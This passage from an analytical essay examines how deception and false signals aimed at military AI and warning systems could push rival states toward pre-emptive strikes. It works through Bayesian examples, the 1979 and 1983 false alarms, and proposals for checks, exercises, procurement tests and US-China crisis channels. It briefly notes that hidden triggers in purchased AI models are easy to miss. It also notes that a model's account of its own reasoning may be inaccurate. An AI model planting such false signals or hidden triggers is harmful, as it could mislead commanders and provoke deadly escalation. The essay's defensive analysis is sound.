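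If a planted report adds 10 points to one side's initial estimate, with the weaker reaction of 0.5, that side's estimate rises from 20% to about 33%. The other side's estimate also rises, from 20% to about 27%, although nobody has deceived it, because it correctly notices that its opponent is more frightened. It would not react if the deceived side hid its fear, but an alert that moves thousands of people and vehicles is hard to hide.

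### What a warning is worth

A warning system changes these estimates much faster than a slow build-up of fear does. Suppose the probability of an attack in any period is 1% before a warning, and the system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of periods without an attack. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain an attack and produce 95 true warnings, while the other 9,900 produce 99 false ones. Since 95 of the 194 warnings are true, a warning raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 49%.

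If an attacker's false signals raise the false alarm rate to 10%, there are 990 false warnings instead of 99. Only 95 of the 1,085 warnings are true, or about 9%. A side that knows about the deception should not strike, since 9% is far below the 40% threshold for striking, but a side that doesn't know still believes a warning has a 49% chance of being true and may strike.

| Chance of attack before the warning | Belief after a warning, if unaware of the deception | Correct belief, given the deception |
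|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 51% |

In the tenser situation in the bottom row, a side that knows about the deception and follows the cost figures strikes anyway, because the correct belief is still 51%. A single warning from the original system is enough to cross the threshold whenever the earlier estimate is above 0.7%, but with the deceived system the estimate must be above about 6.6%. An attacker who wants to provoke a strike therefore has good reason to wait for a crisis, or to create one first.

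The side also has to know its own false alarm rate. It can count false alarms in peacetime, but the count will be too low if the attacker saves the false signals for the crisis. The 95% detection rate is even less certain. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train AI warning systems on simulated data, because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

Knowing about the deception creates its own risk, because a side that discounts all 1,085 warnings also discounts the 95 true ones. An enemy planning a surprise attack could therefore gain by letting the other side discover some of its false alarms. Israel had a related experience in 1973. It partly mobilized in the spring against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and in October, when Egypt presented its preparations as an exercise, Israel mobilized too late.

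Disbelief can also make the other side more willing to attack. If an enemy expects its victim to ignore the warning, it expects to destroy more weapons on the ground. Its loss from striking first might fall from 40 to 30, which would lower its threshold to 30%.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data for an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that feed the system and found no sign of missiles. The sensors were still reliable because the false data had entered the system downstream of them.

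On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported a launch from the United States, followed by four more. Horowitz describes how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, not an attack. Checking the satellite data would have helped less than it did in 1979, because the fault was in that data. Sunlight reflected from clouds had looked like rocket flames. Ground radars could not yet have settled the question, because real missiles would still have been out of range. Petrov relied largely on his reasoning that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles.

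This argument can sharply reduce confidence that an attack is real. If a real first strike would appear as five missiles or fewer 1% of the time, and a fault would do so 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. Seeing so few missiles would then lower a 49% belief that the attack is real to about 2%, and a 91% belief to about 17%.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, because the exercise data showed an attack of a believable size, and a deceiver can choose a believable size too. To defeat both checks, the deceiver would have to show a full-scale attack and make the satellite and radar data match it, which is much harder than producing one false reading. Both incidents were accidents in which nobody was trying to defeat the checks, so they are better evidence of how staffs handle faults than of how they would handle an enemy.

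Horowitz worries that a state that trusted an AI warning system completely might employ fewer watch officers, or none. Even if it kept them, a future Petrov might assume that the machine was right. On the other hand, he notes that armed forces test their systems strictly, want control over their most destructive weapons, and have strong reasons to train operators against automation bias. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. That commitment keeps a person involved, but Petrov also needed a reason to doubt the warning.

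### Less time to decide

Petrov's superiors had little time, and an attacker can try to leave the other side with even less. Take the warning that produces a belief of 49%, and suppose a separate sensor confirms 95% of real attacks but only 5% of false alarms. The belief would rise to about 95% if the sensor confirmed the warning and fall to about 5% if it didn't, and both figures are far from a threshold of 40%. But if the sensor needs ten minutes and the commander has eight, the commander has to decide with a belief of 49%, which is above the threshold.

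Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* quotes General Paul Selva, then the second-highest US officer, as saying in 2018 that the United States would have less than 15 minutes' warning of a North Korean launch. A false report that the missiles are closer, or about to leave their shelters, reduces the time leaders think they have to decide, just as a faster missile would.

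AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to think. Horowitz notes that software which recognised a launch sooner would give them longer to consider their response, and could reduce the pressure to strike hastily. But if AI also speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or delegate launch authority in advance. Which effect is stronger depends on whether leaders keep the time that earlier detection saves. If software detects a launch three minutes earlier but the plan also moves the decision deadline forward by three minutes, they have no more time to think than before.

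Experimental evidence on speed is limited. In a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The report describes the study as exploratory, and the game concerned a conventional conflict, so it shows that this can happen but not how likely it is.

Dominika Kunertova's Atlantic Council study of NATO and AI recommends that the allies agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate command authority for situations that leave little time to decide. This would prevent paralysis among 32 governments, but it would also make the alliance more predictable, and a deceiver who learned the triggers would know what to fake. The recommendation concerns AI-enabled warfare in general, whereas Horowitz's warning about delegation concerns nuclear launch, where a mistake would be far worse.

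### A third party that wants a war

So far the deceiver has been one of the two sides, which would suffer in any war it provoked, but a third party might not. Strategists use the term catalytic war for a conflict that an outsider starts between two others. Schelling raised the general danger early on in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, which listed "mischief-inspired" attack alongside accidental, pre-emptive and false-alarm attack. Horowitz includes third parties among those who might hack or spoof an AI warning system.

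An outsider has to deceive only one side. Suppose it convinces State A that State B is fuelling its missiles. State A then puts its own forces on alert. State B's satellites show aircraft leaving State A's airfields, and its analysts correctly conclude that State A is preparing for war. Even excellent software for detecting fakes would find nothing wrong, because everything the satellites show is genuine.

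When State A accuses State B, State B truthfully denies it. The denial is weak evidence because a guilty State B would have said the same. If 95% of innocent governments and 90% of guilty ones would deny the charge, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of innocence.

Threatening retaliation works poorly against an outsider who expects the two rivals to blame each other. Participants in the Atlantic Council's workshop expected adversaries to exploit the difficulty of establishing who was responsible for an event involving complex AI systems, and what they intended. The study advises NATO to prepare for claims that an attack was an "accident" or a "loss of control", and not to change its red lines in response.

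The outsider's plan also has weaknesses. It needs access to at least one side's information, a good sense of how that side will react, and a moment when the two sides already suspect each other. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that bad information can bring two powers close to a confrontation, but no one is known to have planted it. Rivals who consider that an outsider may be behind a warning can also discount it, just as a side can when it knows its false alarm rate has been raised, but they then risk discounting a real attack.

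Deception can also harm civilians. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn asks who is responsible if false signals mislead an enemy about where forces are and it strikes civilians as a result. He explains that military deception is generally lawful, and that responsibility is easiest to assign when the deceiver takes control of the enemy's weapon and directs it at civilians. Corrupting the enemy's judgment is much harder to treat as control, and treating it that way might excuse the enemy from checking its own targets. In a crisis, each government could therefore plausibly argue that the other was responsible for the deaths.

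### When restraint looks like a trick

Two frightened governments can calm each other only if each believes what the other shows it. Suppose State B wants to end a crisis and pulls its launchers back from the border. State A thinks there is a 30% chance that State B is planning to attack. It estimates that the launch site would look empty 90% of the time if State B were peaceful, but only 10% of the time if State B were planning to attack, because launchers are hard to hide well. After seeing the empty site, State A lowers its estimate of the chance that State B is planning to attack to about 5%.

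Better deception makes the same gesture less reassuring. If software helps an attacker make a site look convincingly empty 60% of the time, State A's estimate falls only to about 22%, even though State B has made the same real concession and weakened its position near the border by as much as before.

Geist and Blumenthal predicted this effect in 2019. They wrote that both sides would find it difficult to be more open even if they earnestly tried, because neither could rule out a high-tech Potemkin village. They expected a "more jittery world" in which states know that they don't know what the enemy is hiding, and so stay on alert longer and spend more on watching each other.

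RAND's 2020 study adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. One plausible reason is that a pause in firing can mean restraint, reloading or a broken radio, and sensor data alone may not be enough to distinguish them. Similarly, the models in Payne's simulated crises could not distinguish an opponent's accidental escalation from a deliberate one.

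Gestures that are hard to fake should still reassure an adversary. Destroying a launcher in front of witnesses is more convincing than driving it away, but a government in a crisis will hesitate to give up weapons it may need the next day.

### Doubting one's own warning system

A warning screen also reassures people when it shows nothing. With the system from the earlier example and a 10% chance of attack, a quiet screen lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. If the staff suspect that an enemy has interfered with the sensors so that the system would detect only half of all attacks, the same quiet screen lowers the estimate only to about 5%. The experts the Atlantic Council consulted put blinding surveillance sensors first on their list of likely actions against military AI.

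Evidence of tampering can raise the estimated probability of an attack above the original 10%, which a quiet screen, however unreliable, cannot do by itself. Suppose an enemy about to attack would leave signs of interference 80% of the time, and an enemy who was only spying would leave them 10% of the time. The signs then have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the estimate from 10% to 47%, which is above the threshold even though no sensor has detected a missile.

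Ordinary faults complicate this calculation because they can look like interference. If they produce the same signs in 40% of peaceful periods, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the correct estimate is about 18%. A staff that knows how often its software fails will stay calmer than one that takes every failure for sabotage. That knowledge is lacking for new systems, because nobody has had time to learn how they normally fail.

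The Atlantic Council study recommends that NATO hide how its sensitive AI systems work, to deter adversaries by making the effects of an attack hard to predict. This would make reflexive control more difficult, since an adversary could not easily predict the software's output. But an adversary who cannot tell how NATO's system works also cannot tell how likely it is to give a false alarm. Under Schelling's logic, this uncertainty gives the adversary another reason to fear the system. The study partly addresses the problem by recommending that NATO keep the ability to tell interference from failure, but that reassures only NATO.

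### Does it matter that the deceived system is AI?

The Atlantic Council expects military AI to create more room for human error and miscalculation, but sees no new kind of vulnerability in it. It bases this on research, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington. Workshop participants considered a fast and lethal attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by strikes, cyber operations, and lasers or microwave weapons. They saw sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to burn out electronics the least likely response and the most escalatory.

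In their discussion, the participants worried more about how close enemy troops were than about a swarm of AI-enabled drones. This supports the study's view that escalation depends on physical effects, not on the use of AI. It also fits the pre-emption model, in which only the costs and the probability of attack affect the decision.

The finding is less reassuring where deception is involved. A government responds to the damage and casualties it believes have occurred, and it learns of them through the same sensors, software and staff. In the workshop scenario the attack had really happened, so we can infer little from it about how participants would have reacted to reports of an attack that might not have happened. The participants were also policy experts and scholars holding a discussion, and they did not have to decide within minutes.

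The study expects errors, especially under time pressure. Participants and interviewees ranked people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. In the study's "minority report" scenario, AI brings no decisive advantage, but governments believe it does, so nuclear powers interpret routine exercises as cover for a first strike. The study considers it more plausible that AI will change warfare without making adversaries more afraid of each other.

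In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are destroying leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he said this would weaken the United States' ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. He also said AI had made faster and more ambitious missions possible. The claim that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict appears only in the headline.

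Bradley warns that deception can lead people to disbelieve true information. If five allies must all accept a genuine warning before they act together, and each has a 90% chance of accepting it, all five will do so about 59% of the time. If widespread fakery cuts each ally's chance to 70%, all five will accept the warning only about 17% of the time. This assumes that they judge independently, whereas real allies share intelligence and persuade each other. An enemy who expects them to disagree may still decide that an attack is worth the risk. Bradley bases his warning on experience, including convincing fakes that his staff made of him as a joke, but gives no data on how often deception has weakened deterrence.

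### Can uncertainty preserve deterrence?

Edward Geist, who wrote the 2019 essay with Blumenthal, is more reassuring about whether nuclear forces can survive. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he gives reasons to think that mobile missiles and submarines will remain safe, although many analysts fear that AI will find them and so make it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike. He also argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if these forces remain safe.

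Lin (2025) explains two of them in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. The first concerns unreliable data. To decide which reports to ignore, a program needs a theory about which sources are unreliable, and it cannot get that theory from the same reports unless it already treats some of them as reliable. Adding sensors produces more reports of the same uncertain quality.

The other reason is that the work of reconciling reports can grow faster than the available computing power. Each new report rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also has to fit with all the others. If each of 20 reports might be true or false, there are about a million combinations. With 40 reports, there are about a trillion. An attacker can't use the result if the launchers move before the calculation finishes.

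Lin sees limits to this argument. It applies to the worst cases, and many real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also look for approximate answers, which take much less work but depend on assumptions that may be wrong. An enemy can create difficult cases and break such assumptions, so the theory probably gives more protection against a deceiver than against an ordinary cluttered landscape.

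Geist also expects states to respond if their retaliatory forces become easier to find, and Lin considers it absurd to think a government would do nothing. The hider knows its own forces better than the finder does and can test decoys and other countermeasures against them. Horowitz notes that to destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass on their locations, and hit them before they moved.

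Such deception can stabilise a crisis. Suppose State A has 100 mobile launchers, and State B can strike 100 sites with a 90% chance of destroying the target at each. If State B knows where every launcher is, about ten survive. If State A adds 300 decoys that State B cannot distinguish from real launchers, State B hits only about 25 real ones, and about 77 survive. State B would then face far greater retaliation for a first strike, so its pre-emption threshold rises.

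Deception about where weapons are therefore tends to raise the threshold for striking first, whereas deception about whether an attack is coming raises the estimated likelihood of attack that a side compares with that threshold. One operation can do both. If State A keeps its decoys moving all year, State B gets used to them and learns mainly that a first strike would fail. But if State A sends 300 decoys out of their garages in the middle of a crisis, State B may see 400 launchers preparing to fire.

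Geist's argument is also weaker where governments don't believe it. According to a RAND workshop report described by Defense One in 2018, a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A state could create that impression with a boast or a staged demonstration. Horowitz thinks nuclear powers that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. A bluff about tracking could therefore push such a state towards a faster and more automatic warning system, with fewer people to catch a false alarm.

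## Checks before action and what they cost in time

A headquarters can catch many false alarms by checking them before it acts. Some checks take time during a crisis, while others take months to prepare but almost no time to run. An enemy can exploit a slow headquarters as well as a gullible one, so a check has to justify the delay it causes.

### A second source with its own origin

Suppose a headquarters thinks there is a 49% chance that the vehicles in the wood are a missile launcher and its escort, and that otherwise they are civilian lorries. It sends a drone that detects a real launcher 91% of the time and mistakes lorries for one 10% of the time. If the drone finds no launcher, the likelihood ratio is 9% ÷ 90%, or 1/10:

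new odds = 49/51 × 1/10 ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

If the drone does report a launcher, the probability rises to about 90%.

The drone helps because its report has a separate origin. Staff therefore have to trace a report to its origin before they count it as confirmation, which is quick if the origin is on record and may take hours if it isn't. An enemy who expects the drone can also camouflage a real launcher. If that raises the drone's chance of missing it from 9% to 45%, the likelihood ratio is 1/2, and an empty-looking wood lowers the estimate only to about 32%.

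The best evidence for this check comes from accidents, such as the NORAD false alarm of 1979 and the report about the Chinese ship, rather than deliberate deceptions.

### When waiting costs lives

Suppose a strike on the wood kills 20 civilians if the vehicles are lorries. If they are a launcher and it fires, its missile kills 60 people. Assuming a strike always stops the launcher, and not counting its crew, an immediate strike causes about 0.51 × 20 = 10.2 expected deaths.

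If the headquarters waits for the drone, it can still make two mistakes. The drone may mistake lorries for a launcher, which adds about 1.0 expected deaths, or miss a real launcher, which adds about 2.6. The launcher may also fire before the drone reports. If the chance that a real launcher does so is q, the total is:

expected deaths from waiting = 3.7 + 26.8 × q

This reaches 10.2 when q is about 24%. If a real launcher is equally likely to fire at any moment in the next hour, the headquarters can afford to wait for nearly 15 minutes. The answer changes greatly if the missile would hit a ship and kill 200 people:

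| Deaths if the launcher fires | Expected deaths from an immediate strike | Expected deaths from waiting, if the launcher can't fire first | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.2 | 3.7 | About 15 minutes |
| 200 | 10.2 | 9.8 | About 15 seconds |

The drone is barely worth using to protect the ship, even if it reports at once, because it misses 9% of real launchers. A more reliable check would justify a longer wait. Real commanders can't put such exact figures on their choices, and the law of armed conflict also requires them to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military.

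A crew facing a missile 15 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second has 50 seconds to act, so any check that takes longer has to happen beforehand. The Gettysburg's operators could have learned about their faulty identification system in a two-minute briefing at the shift change, which would not have delayed any shot at a real missile.

### More proof for acts that nobody can undo

A headquarters can also require more evidence for a drastic act than for a cautious one. The evidence needed depends on the harm from each kind of mistake:

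threshold for acting = harm from acting wrongly ÷ (harm from acting wrongly + harm from wrongly holding back)

Suppose boarding an innocent Chinese ship does 90 units of harm, and letting a real weapons cargo pass does 10. Boarding is then justified only if the probability that the ship is carrying weapons is above 90%. Following an innocent ship at a distance might do only one unit of harm, so the threshold for following is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A probability of 49% would justify following the ship but would be far too low to justify boarding it.

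This rule guards against going straight from one doubtful report to the most dangerous response. The case for it rests on arithmetic and common sense rather than a trial. It takes little time to apply, and following the ship allows days to find better evidence. The rule is less useful when there is no cautious alternative, as with a launcher that may fire within minutes. A headquarters that demanded near certainty in that case would help an enemy who only needs to create doubt.

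### Labels on AI-written reports

Labeling the false report about the Chinese ship would have taken only seconds. The incident is a good argument for labels, but it doesn't show that busy readers would act on them.

Labels also become less useful as they become more common. If a headquarters receives 100 reports a day and an officer needs 20 minutes to trace the finding in each labelled report to its evidence, checking five labelled reports takes less than two hours, but checking 80 takes almost 27 hours. Most reports could soon carry a label as AI spreads through the Pentagon. Labelling individual claims would then be better, because readers could tell a chatbot's inference about a cargo from a paragraph in which it only corrected the grammar.

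IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommends that the Pentagon keep logs and human-readable traces of the system's reasoning so staff can audit its output. A log of the documents the system retrieved would probably be more reliable than the reasoning traces, since a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

### A named person who answers for the check

When many people handle a target, each may assume that somebody else has verified it. In an IAPS memo, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also recommend requiring operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support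 systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the flawed assumption that such systems leave human judgment intact.

They report no trial of either measure. A named person might help in cases like the strike on the school in Minab, where a note and a warning apparently existed but nobody connected them to the target list.

Reviewing targets takes far more time than naming someone to answer for the reviews. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 targets in a day, about the reported rate against Iran, and each target goes through six stages with a ten-minute review at each. The reviews take 1,000 working hours. A targeting team of 20 has only 480 hours in a day, even working around the clock, so it would have to cut each review to less than five minutes, get more staff or strike fewer targets. If it does none of these, the named person will answer for checks that nobody had time to make.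 That person therefore needs the authority to slow the strikes down.

### Exercises with corrupted data

Staff can practise most of these checks in peacetime. Davitch (2026), in *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, proposes that red teams, which play the enemy, plant false information during 48-hour readiness exercises. Davitch, a US Air Force colonel who teaches at the National Defense University, thinks US doctrine on information concentrates on offence and gives troops too little guidance on protecting their own judgment.

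He suggests testing whether a unit can take a target from detection to engagement while an enemy feeds it false reports, spoofed communications or deepfake orders. Assessors would ask whether analysts recognised the false information, whether commanders weighed the evidence correctly, and whether the final order was right and on time. Excessive delay would count as a failure, so a unit couldn't pass by checking everything without regard to time.

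Some of Davitch's other measures are much weaker. He would track whether 95% of personnel had completed the training and whether the programme had committed more than 90% of its funds. A force could meet both targets without ever detecting a fake. Davitch accepts that these measures show only whether the programme is on track, and wants to measure its effects later.

*Bias Vs. Bots*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, proposes a course for officers that would add "cognitive checkpoints" to the planning process. At each one, the staff would ask which assumptions their assessment rests on, what else could explain the evidence, whether bias or emotion is affecting them, and who benefits. At two minutes a question, each checkpoint would take eight minutes, which is usually feasible for a planning staff but too long for a missile crew. The article also describes an exercise, Operation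 Broken Signal, in which participants face 45 to 60 minutes of overload and false reports, then have 30 minutes to decide. Including the briefing and review, the exercise lasts about three to four hours.

One of the article's case studies shows how hard the question of who benefits can be. In 2022, Ukraine repeatedly announced a coming offensive near Kherson, and Russia moved troops there from Kharkiv. Ukraine then attacked at Kharkiv and retook about 6,000 square kilometres within three days. A Russian staff officer who asked who would gain from moving the troops might have suspected a trick. But Ukraine did attack near Kherson and eventually recaptured the city, so dismissing the announcement would also have been a mistake. The article sensibly treats benefit as a reason to look for more evidence and warns that asking who benefits can reinforce what officers already believe.

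Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that scripted exercises may teach officers how to succeed in a familiar scenario instead of how to respond to an opponent who adapts. Good human red teams need experienced people and long preparation, so Garinet and Murphy suggest using AI to generate more varied opponents.

Officers who know that an exercise contains fakes may also become too suspicious. Suppose 5 of 100 reports are false, and a unit rejects 4 of them but also a fifth of the 95 true ones. It has then rejected 23 reports, 19 of which were true. Assessors should count the true reports a unit rejects as well as the fakes it catches, and run some exercises with no deception.

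Both courses are still proposals, with no results yet. Davitch expects his programme to take 36 months, with six for doctrine, then 12 for training, 12 for exercises and six for assessment. Armed forces would replace their AI models several times in that period, so the training has to teach habits that don't depend on one product.

### Tests against deception before purchase

Training a headquarters' staff can't fix a weakness in the software they all use. An IAPS memo recommends that the Pentagon set purchasing standards for resistance to manipulation and test systems on simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. Suppliers would also have to declare where people can't interpret a system's reasoning. The US defence authorization act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, and the memo calls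 for more testing before that framework is ready.

Such tests take no time during the crisis, but they need many trials. A deception that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of 300 independent trials. A buyer who wants reasonable confidence that a known deception works less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 trials in which it fails every time. Software can run that many in an afternoon, but a field test with real decoys would take a month at ten trials a day.

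Even a perfect score covers only the tricks the testers tried, and hidden triggers are especially easy to miss. The buyer has to repeat the tests after an update, since a new version may fail tests the old one passed.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats military AI as a race. It says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where a system may not do quite what its users intend. It aims to give forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to remove obstacles such as slow certification and contracting. On this view, a long test programme also harms troops, because they fight with worse tools while they wait.

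A month-long field test with decoys would use up all 30 days before the Pentagon's deadline. The Pentagon could meet that deadline for office software and still require longer tests for software that helps choose targets.

Supporters of speed also have a good argument about decisions in the field, which can rest on an outdated snapshot of the situation. To remedy this, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* that machines continuously monitor and interpret the situation and carry out orders within limits that people set, while a person still makes the decision. They consider it unacceptable to delegate the decision as well, because that would gain speed but sacrifice accountability.

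They offer no measurements, and observing a decoy more often does not make the reports independent. But machines could make checking faster. If software sent a drone as soon as a suspicious launcher appeared, the second report might arrive before the commander had finished reading the first. The safety gain would disappear if the headquarters used the saved time to strike more targets.

Garinet and Murphy are right that waiting for complete information can be fatal in combat, but a commander can often get one more independent report without waiting for certainty.

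### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments can try to prevent a false alarm from starting a war by agreeing to keep people in control and by talking to each other during a crisis. The United States and China have begun to do both, but their first official talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls.

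The two countries nevertheless reached an accord in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House's wording at the time was narrower, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording rules out a machine that launches by itself, but not an AI warning system that gives a president false information. The requirement adds no delay beyond the time a person needs to decide.

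In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Before that meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

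Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human. Boarding one ship may not count as a major operation, so the narrower promise may not cover it.

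The Chinese wording was more general. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when they would apply. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the promise of human involvement would work.

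The November exchange produced a broad promise and more talks, but neither AsiaOne nor KJZZ reports an agreed definition of an incident or a working channel. The promise also does little about deception, because people were involved throughout when US forces prepared to board the Chinese ship and when the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets.

### What a crisis channel can do about a false picture

A channel between two governments is most useful when one can tell the other something the other can check. Suppose that after an explosion near State A's border, State A puts the chance that State B attacked at 40%. If State B only denies responsibility, the estimate falls to about 39%, using the earlier figures for denials. If State B instead says that one of its drones crashed at a named place, State A can look for the wreckage. It would find matching wreckage 80% of the time if the story is true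 and 10% of the time if the story is a cover for an attack, so finding it lowers the estimate from 40% to about 8%.

A government needs time to check what another government tells it about an AI incident, so the message has to arrive early. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. A report that passes from a company to a ministry and then abroad could easily take longer than a missile flight. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that messages about nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

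The governments also have to agree on what the channel is for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end. Deception is a harder problem, because a headquarters that doesn't know its picture of the situation is false may never report an incident.

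The other state can sometimes reveal the error. If a third party has convinced State A that State B is fuelling its missiles, State B might use the channel to ask why State A's aircraft are taking off. State A could then name the missile site and ask for evidence that no missiles are being fuelled there. But this would reveal what State A can see, or thinks it can see, so its intelligence service may refuse. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

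Messages can also be lies, and an outsider might try to forge them. Codes agreed in advance can show that a message came from the other government, but not that it is true. In the same Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction. He adds that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.
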